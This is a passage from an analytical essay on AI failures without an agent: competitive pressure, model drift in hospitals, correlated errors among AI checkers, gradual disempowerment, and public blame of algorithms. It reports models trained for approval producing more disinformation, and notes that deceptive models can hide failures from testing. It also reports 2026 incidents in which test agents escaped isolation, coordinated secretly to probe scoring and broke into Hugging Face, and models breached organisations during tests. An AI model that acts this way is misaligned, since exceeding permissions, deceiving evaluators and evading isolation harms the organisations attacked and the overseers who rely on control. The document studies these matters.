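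Nintil also argues the essay makes these traps look harder to escape than they are. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who objects. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it. Nintil answers that people would complain to their families over dinner, discover that they all agreed, and spread the word. In real life, people in such dilemmas often know one another and expect to meet again, which gives them reasons to cooperate. Nintil concedes that this may fail where a regime controls what people know.

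Science and government also seem to have avoided the worst. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) observes that scientists have worked together to improve poor statistical methods, and that governments give companies only limited amounts of public money. Alexander had used both as examples, but of weaker traps, in which something holds the competition back. He also discusses what restrains competition more generally, including spare resources, the need to please customers, and enforced agreements. So he doesn't claim that competition always leads to the worst outcome, but he fears that new technology will weaken these restraints.

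The personification may have influenced Alexander's remedy. Solving the lake problem required someone to collect a fine, but at the end of *Meditations on Moloch* he writes that "Only another god can kill Moloch", by which he means a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition. He argues that any smaller authority will itself face competitors, and this argument doesn't depend on the metaphor. But talk of gods makes one all-powerful ruler seem a more natural answer than many separate agreements. He admits that giving someone such power risks tyranny.

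### Moloch's Bargain

Eleven years later, AI researchers used the name for an effect they had measured. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another AI model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages.

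In one method, the researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. A further AI model then checked the messages for problems:

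| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

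Nine of the ten rates rose, four of them by less than half a percentage point and the largest two by about three points. The abstract makes the effect sound larger by reporting relative changes, so Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent becomes "188.6% more disinformation". It pairs that increase with Llama's gain in votes and doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation rate fell on the same task.

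El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That makes it more plausible that a company could profit from such training. But further training of any kind might have made the models less honest, so comparing them with untrained models can't show that the pursuit of approval was the cause. Adding a model trained on randomly picked messages would help to separate the effect of pursuing approval from the effect of further training.

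The results also fit the second half of Alexander's argument, that the advantage disappears once everyone has it. In the sales task, Llama trained with text feedback won 55.9 per cent of contests against the untrained Llama, but only 50.5 per cent against a Llama trained by the other method. Both trained versions misrepresented products slightly more often than the untrained one. Still, developers in such a market could choose to reward accuracy as well as approval.

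Training a model to compete for votes also added an enemy to one candidate's statements. Before training, the model described him as a defender of the Constitution without saying who was attacking it. Afterward, it described him as fighting an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". The voters were simulated, so this doesn't show that real voters would have preferred the version with a villain.

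## Which AI failures have no villain?

El and Zou changed their models by training them. Other AI failures happen without any new decision, when the world changes around a system that stays the same.

### An alarm that rang too often

Many American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

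*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Daily sepsis alerts still rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363.

This may be a case of drift, because the model was assessing patients with a disease that didn't exist when its makers built it. But the researchers didn't measure how accurate the alerts were. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

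The pandemic also changed hospitals within weeks, whereas drift is usually gradual. The nurses noticed the problem because the system began sending more alerts. If it had started missing patients instead, they would have had no extra alerts to complain about.

### How quickly do models drift?

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which of its patients will die or go into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tested it on the records of more than five million veterans a year. Among the 10 per cent of patients it rated most at risk, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3 per cent to 14.3 per cent between the first and last years of the study. As a result, the algorithm wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people.

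Most of this fall has a simple explanation. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, and in both years it caught about 48 per cent of those who went on to die or enter hospital. But such outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of all patients, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. The share of flagged patients who had a bad outcome was therefore

first year: 0.48 × 3.8% / 10% ≈ 18%

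last year: 0.48 × 3.0% / 10% ≈ 14%

So the algorithm was still about as good at finding these patients, but a flag was now a weaker sign that a patient was one of them. This matters because the health service uses the flagged group to judge its work, for example by checking how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the years before the pandemic.

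*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a steadier decline in fraud detection. The study tested models on four successive periods, using a score that combines how many frauds a model catches with how many of its alarms are right. Without retraining, a model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained model did better but also declined, from 0.30 to 0.22, so later frauds may simply have been harder to detect.

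Other medical models have lasted well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models from Hong Kong that predicted deaths in 2018. About 85 per cent of the time, a model trained only on 2008 data rated a patient who died as higher risk than a patient who survived, compared with 88 per cent for one trained on 2017 data. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found no drift over a year, although the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data.

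Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation, and none kept the performance it had shown in testing before deployment. Calibration usually worsened first. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, 20 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. The Hong Kong figures measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, which can stay good while the risk estimates become wrong.

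Kopanitsa also found that missing and late data gave early warning of trouble, whereas staff could check the predictions only once they knew patients' outcomes. Nobody intends drift, but a hospital that never looks for missing or late data may still be careless.

### Five checkers with one blind spot

Hospitals and companies can protect themselves against a faulty system by having others check its work. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose five AI systems check every decision, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about the same case is

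0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003, or 1 in 3.2 million

Now suppose the five systems share a blind spot covering 4 per cent of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and each makes its other mistakes independently. All five then fail together in about 4 per cent of cases, or 1 in 25.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One given checker is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Most of the five are wrong | 0.12% | 4% |
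| All five are wrong | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 25 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a buyer who tests each system separately can't detect the problem. Adding five more checkers with the same blind spot wouldn't help either.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

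The 60 per cent can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Some agreement is also natural, since a question may have one very plausible wrong answer that people taking the test might choose too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests more directly whether using more models helps. On its legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model was usually right. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but a vote among 15 fairly good models should have been almost perfect if their mistakes had been independent.

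*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because errors can be correlated without any shared flaw. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The size of this effect depends on the questions, and the human figures come from earlier research.

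### Many employers, one algorithm

A shared mistake can do more harm when it affects the same person repeatedly. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that may not help if they all use the same software. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, America's largest companies by revenue, use the same service to screen CVs. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) cites a claim by HireVue, another hiring service, that more than 700 companies use it. Companies using the same service may choose different settings, so these figures don't show how often they reject the same people.

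Employers can fall into a coordination failure like the one on Alexander's lake without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two competing firms that can each choose applicants by their own method or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet if both adopt it, they can make worse choices overall than if both had kept their own methods. Replacing one hiring manager wouldn't prevent this.

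Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. But sensible firms don't rank applicants at random, and some of the people every firm rejected were presumably unsuitable. A comparison with 20 human recruiters would be more useful, because recruiters often agree with each other too.

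In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, so a shared model couldn't reduce the number of jobs. The people who got jobs did better when all firms used the same model, because every firm liked the same applicants, and those applicants could choose the jobs they wanted most.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone will be shut out everywhere. They are more persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm provides poorer information than a variety of them. The five checkers illustrate why this could be true, since asking one source five times adds much less than asking five independent ones.

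### The hot mess

So far the mistakes have been consistent. A system can also give a different wrong answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind is more common and how this changes as tasks get longer. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy has only bias, so its incoherence is 0. A scale that is right on average but reads 2 kg too high or too low each time has only variance, so its incoherence is 1.

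The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually ran each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. Other versions gave similar results.

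The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

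Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but it can't remove bias, correct a blind spot that several models share, or undo an action that has already damaged a reactor. A model can be inconsistent from one attempt to the next and still tend to make the same mistakes as other models.

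### What a share of the error leaves out

Critics objected that incoherence is only a share, so it tells us little when the total error is tiny. For example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 90% |

Model B looks much less coherent than Model A, but its total error is only a hundredth as large. A very capable system could have errors like Model B's and still pursue a goal effectively. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues say they measured what errors are like rather than how often they occur, but the prediction about industrial accidents depends on both.

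The design also leaves out deceptive models. A model that behaves well during testing and pursues another aim later makes no errors for the researchers to record. Its failures would count as bias if they were seen, but a successful deceiver would hide them.

The researchers acknowledge a related limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers, so training was unlikely to have rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers do reward the wrong thing. They therefore treat the pursuit of badly chosen goals as a continuing problem, and their prediction mainly concerns goals that nobody trained for.

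Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds that the measure can't detect a model that gradually loses touch with reality while staying consistent and passing its tests. She founded a company that sells a way to detect this, so she has an interest in the problem. Her point is sound for tests that nobody updates, because the drift won't show up as an error if the answer key is as out of date as the model. With a current key, it would show up as bias.

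The finding about longer tasks is therefore good evidence about how these models failed on these tests, but much weaker evidence that more powerful systems will fail without pursuing any goal.

### Why was the slope so steep?

AI can also do harm without making any errors. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people usually divide AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural risks, which come from how technology changes people's situation and incentives. Changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce such a risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

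One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country feels safer if it knows that it could strike back after an attack, for instance from submarines that the enemy can't find. If AI makes submarines easier to track, each side may fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, which gives it a reason to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if every system worked correctly and no AI took part in the fighting.

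This is possible but has not happened. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is also uncertain. Some historians think rigid railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly, but others dispute how much the timetables mattered.

A failure with a structural cause can still have a culprit. Leaders who order a nuclear strike know they will kill people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also look at why Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking before the Arizona crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. This pressure helps explain their decision, but they still made it.

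### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because both depend on people. Firms need workers, whose wages let them buy what they want, and states need citizens to pay taxes. If AI replaces most human labour, this dependence weakens. For example, a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

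No AI has to seek power for this to happen. A company that requires people to approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so replacing a cautious manager with a reckless one would only make the change happen sooner. The effects could also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising, win more favourable laws and grow richer still.

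Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing. The researchers think this could end in human extinction and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

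Their paper argues from incentives rather than measurements. Its weakest step may be the assumption that competition leaves almost no room for choice, which was also a weakness in Alexander's account of Moloch. Voters would still have power for much of the transition and could tax AI or require human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same pressures would weaken politics too, but that depends on companies gaining influence faster than governments respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption in such scenarios, that AI keeps improving steadily while people lose power. If mass unemployment or political unrest slowed AI development, the process might stall.

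Gradual disempowerment can happen without villains, but it might well involve some, such as executives who lobbied against worker protections while knowing what would follow.

### Is it an accident if someone was negligent?

People disagree about where to draw the line around failures like these. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader suggests that unintended harm caused by negligence falls between an accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that calling something an accident needn't excuse anybody. People call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

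An agentless failure, as defined here, can involve negligence. Cases are harder when the machine seems to have an aim. Researchers trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Nobody wanted this, but Dennett's intentional stance works well, because anyone who assumed the agent was trying to get to the right could have predicted what it would do.

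More capable systems have also pursued goals that their developers didn't intend, including in several incidents with AI agents in 2026. Agentless failure is therefore only one class of AI failure, and some events involve more than one. For example, if an AI agent pursued the wrong goal and five AI monitors with the same blind spot all missed it, there would be something like an agent behind the first failure but not the second.

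## Does talk of rogue AI help or hurt attention to failures without an agent?

If an AI agent disobeyed its instructions and its monitors missed it, news reports would probably say more about the agent than about the monitors. People call an AI system rogue when it pursues aims of its own against the wishes of its makers or users. Such a system gives a reporter something close to a villain, which a drifting sepsis alarm does not. The evidence on stories and blame suggests three predictions about AI failures that have no agent behind them:

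- People will feel less outrage at them, because outrage depends heavily on motive.
- People who retell them will add or enlarge a culprit, such as an executive, an operator or the AI model itself.
- People will judge the damage as smaller than if someone had intended it.

Several teams have tested the prediction about outrage, though they studied discrimination rather than drift or correlated error. Researchers have tested the other two predictions much less.

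### Outrage at a biased algorithm

Amazon once built an algorithm to screen job applicants that marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped it and said it had never used it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues drew on this case for eight studies with 3,978 participants before exclusions. In a typical study, people read about a technology company that hired almost no women as engineers because the initial screening gave women lower ratings. Some read that an algorithm had produced the ratings, and others that a human resources specialist had.

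In the second study, which had 770 participants after exclusions, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. People also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced (59 against 75), and this difference accounted statistically for the whole gap in outrage. But 59 is still high for software, and participants rated the algorithm's intention not to hire women at 54, so many of them evidently saw some motive in it. A failure in which people saw no motive, such as drift, might provoke even less outrage.

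The team first tested 240 people and found a gap that could easily have been chance (p = .098), so they enlarged the sample. This raises the risk of a false result, but they registered the extension in advance and corrected for the added risk. Five further experiments also found the gap, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap, probably the best guide to the general public, came from the largest of these samples, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. In this sample the gap was clear among men but not quite significant among women, the group the algorithm had harmed.

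The sixth study varied the motive directly by changing what 783 people read about the algorithm's programmers. The table gives average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who discriminated | Outrage |
|---|---|
| A human resources specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company run by men that paid women less | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its programmers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women that paid everyone equally | 4.96 |

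So mentioning a sexist programmer raised outrage back to the level for a sexist human. Some readers may have been angry about a separate wrong, the software company's treatment of its own staff. But the result still suggests that a campaigner against a biased algorithm has good reason to look for a bigoted programmer, even if the bias came from old hiring records.

Describing the algorithm as humanlike did not have this effect. In the seventh study, some people read that the algorithm formed its own tastes and opinions, and others read that it was a tool that did calculations. The humanlike version seemed more prejudiced to readers (60 against 46), but outrage averaged 52 for both. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more inclined to trust and forgive a machine that seems human. So personification alone may not be enough to make people angrier.

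### Does the company get off lightly?

In the last of the eight studies, 225 men read about women who sued a company for intentional discrimination after not getting jobs there. The participants rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 when a person had. But they had also read that such a claim requires proof of prejudice, and they had good reason to be less sure that an algorithm was prejudiced. The study doesn't show that they would also have excused the company for failing to check its software.

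When the team measured outrage at the company instead of at the discrimination, the algorithm's advantage mostly disappeared. Before they heard about the discrimination, people were angrier at a company that screened CVs with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than at one that used a human specialist (11). The news raised their outrage less if the company had used an algorithm, but outrage still ended at 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, a difference that could have been chance.

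A study of 155 technology workers in Norway found less outrage at the algorithm too, but no significant difference in how much people wanted the company to apologise, carry out an audit and hire more women. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Still, in the crash-report experiments, blame also changed more than support for remedies did.

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) also reports a weaker reaction to algorithms. Across six experiments, people were less eager to punish an algorithm than a person for discrimination, apparently because they thought the algorithm had less free will. They had a stronger wish to punish an algorithm when it was more humanlike. This differs from the result of Bigman's seventh study, perhaps because wanting to punish an algorithm is not quite the same as being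 outraged at what it did.

Bigman's participants judged harm to other people, whereas *For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) examined how people react when a decision goes against them. Its six experiments had 2,794 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults in the United States. People thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when AI had made it, and they reacted less negatively, partly because they saw AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced this difference. The outrage gap might therefore shrink as people hear about more cases of biased software. However, the Norwegian workers who said they knew most about AI showed the largest gap. Knowing how such systems work may make people less inclined to see malice in them, while being reminded of bias makes them aware that the system can still treat them unfairly.

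The clearest exception comes from the Netherlands. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,483 people held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Dutch participants may have had a real case in mind. Their tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. People may also expect more of a public office than of an employer.

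Participants in the Dutch experiment held a public body more responsible for an algorithm it had built itself than for one developed outside. This matters for correlated error, because 50 hospitals that bought the same faulty system could each escape some of the responsibility.

So there is good evidence that people feel somewhat less outrage at discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, but much weaker evidence that they blame the organisation less.

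### Who gets the blame instead?

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its resident doctors off the priority list for COVID-19 vaccines. Only 7 of more than 1,300 got a dose, although some administrators and people working remotely were on it. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used five stories based on real incidents, including one like Stanford's. Each of 180 people read three of the stories and divided up the responsibility. On average they gave 40 per cent to the programmers, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and only 8 to the AI. This suggests that when an AI system does something wrong, most people blame the humans behind it.

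But the question practically guaranteed that participants would name a culprit, because it described each event as a moral violation and they couldn't answer that nobody was responsible. To test whether people add culprits unprompted, researchers would have to let them retell a story of drift in their own words.

People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale went with about 4 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3 fewer for the company, though the shares had to add up to 100, so more blame for the AI had to mean less for others. Joo's later experiments, which gave the AI a name, an age and hobbies, confirmed that a more humanlike AI gets more of the blame.

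Other studies suggest that blame tends to shift to other parties rather than disappear. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that when drivers and soldiers were less involved in the harm, people blamed them less and other parties more. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed either a human or a machine, the less they blamed the other.

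One reason to worry about stories in which the model itself is the villain is that its makers may gain from them. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Families of dead patients allege that the company used an algorithm to deny the patients care their doctors had approved, while knowing that the algorithm was wrong 90 per cent of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. If the families are right, the culprits knew what they were doing, and anyone who blames "the algorithm" is blaming the wrong party. The Horizon case involved the opposite mistake, because people were blamed for the software's failures.

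Killoran and Park don't want institutions to dismiss people who blame an AI system, though, because the complaint may help to find the fault. "I don't know how it works" suggests that somebody needs to explain the system better. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that staff need the power to overrule it, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system has crossed a moral line. This approach is sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether sorting complaints this way finds faults faster. The approach also depends on somebody complaining, and a patient whom a drifting model has failed to flag may never know that a model was involved.

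### Does the damage seem smaller?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people underrate the damage from an AI failure without an agent. The research on harm magnification suggests only that the damage would seem smaller than equal damage done on purpose.

The nearest evidence is in Bigman's first study. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a specialist had systematically given women lower ratings. They then rated how far they agreed that the algorithm or specialist had discriminated and had treated men and women differently. Agreement averaged 80 out of 100 for the algorithm and 89 for the specialist, although the facts were the same. Participants may have seen the algorithm's unequal treatment as smaller, or they may have been less sure that the word "discriminated" applies to software. We can't tell which from this study.

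### The claim that doom stories crowd out other harms

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and the Washington Post published a similar piece a week later. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the *Nature* editorial.

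Those who think talk of rogue AI hurts argue that attention is limited, so a legislator who spends the morning on superintelligence has less time for biased software. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against such software, said that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms takes money and legislators' attention away from the existing harms. Critics add that talk of doom suits technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful and delays rules about what they do now. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also warned in 2023 against letting speculation crowd out nearer problems, so at least one technology company thought it would benefit more from shifting the discussion away from doom.

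The worry has spread well beyond campaigners. *WHO and artificial intelligence* separates "strong" AI narratives, about humanlike or superintelligent machines, from "weak" ones, about particular applications, and notes that critics have long said that the strong kind distracts from current harms. In line with the evidence on what makes a good story, a researcher quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that vivid thought experiments make a dangerous superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

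Even people who want to talk about present harms often choose ones with villains. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term risks it lists are cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, nearly all of which come from people with bad intentions. Even if talk of AI doom stopped, attention might not turn next to failures without an agent, such as drift.

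### Testing the claim on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, only about AI as a threat to humanity, only about its immediate harms or only about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

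The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = .051). In the third and largest, people rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

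The simple average of those last two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

These ratings can't fully settle the dispute, because critics such as Buolamwini worry about limited money and time, and people can rate every risk as serious. Someone can give both fire and flood 9 out of 10, but a town council can't spend the same money on both. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of coverage.

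The "immediate harms" in these experiments were also familiar ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and none involved drift or correlated error. People who have heard about biased algorithms for years may keep worrying about them whatever else they read. The public may also pay so little attention to drift and correlated error that doom stories could hardly reduce it.

### Grants, an executive order and a summit

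Budgets and agendas are a better place to look for crowding out because they have limits. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, when AI doom had been in the news for months, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual average from about $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work focused on present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose over the same period.

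President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which was a setback both for people worried about present harms and for those worried about catastrophe.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk related to existential danger, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that present harms were better left to each country and to international processes already under way. That may be right, but an international summit gets more attention from ministers and journalists than a national regulator's working group does.

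All this happened in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when interest in every AI topic was growing, and grants can take months to arrange. Grants for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of doom. Such crowding out would be easier to see in a year when total attention stayed the same. Eisensee and Strömberg showed that the Olympics can push a disaster out of the news, so newsrooms have limited space. But two AI stories may not compete the way a disaster and the Olympics do, because an editor who has just run one AI story may want another.

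None of these figures measures attention to drift or correlated error either. That would require counting the articles, grants and rules that deal with checking AI systems after installation, or with many organisations relying on the same model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

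METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

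Fortune's headline that month was "OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face". The news agency Agence France-Presse used "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report". These headlines are accurate, since the agents did have aims they had no permission to pursue. The investigators also took those aims seriously, and the title of METR's report refers to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

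But the headlines leave out two failures that didn't depend on any agent's goals. The isolation didn't work, and OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. By the replacement test, these failures matter a great deal. Swapping one of the roughly 700 agents for another would have changed very little, but working isolation might have stopped them from coordinating. The word "rogue" also suggests a grudge or a plan to escape, while METR describes a much more mundane motive.

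On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a related case in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that people had set up wrongly. The Turkish agency Anadolu's headline was "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", which makes the models the subject and doesn't mention the faulty set-up.

Three headlines are too few to generalize from, and a headline has room for only one cause. The articles may well have explained the others. A proper comparison would require collecting all the coverage and counting the sentences about the agents' aims, the faulty set-up and the people in charge.

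The story about rogue agents also drew attention to the company that was supposed to be controlling them. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

### The best case for each side

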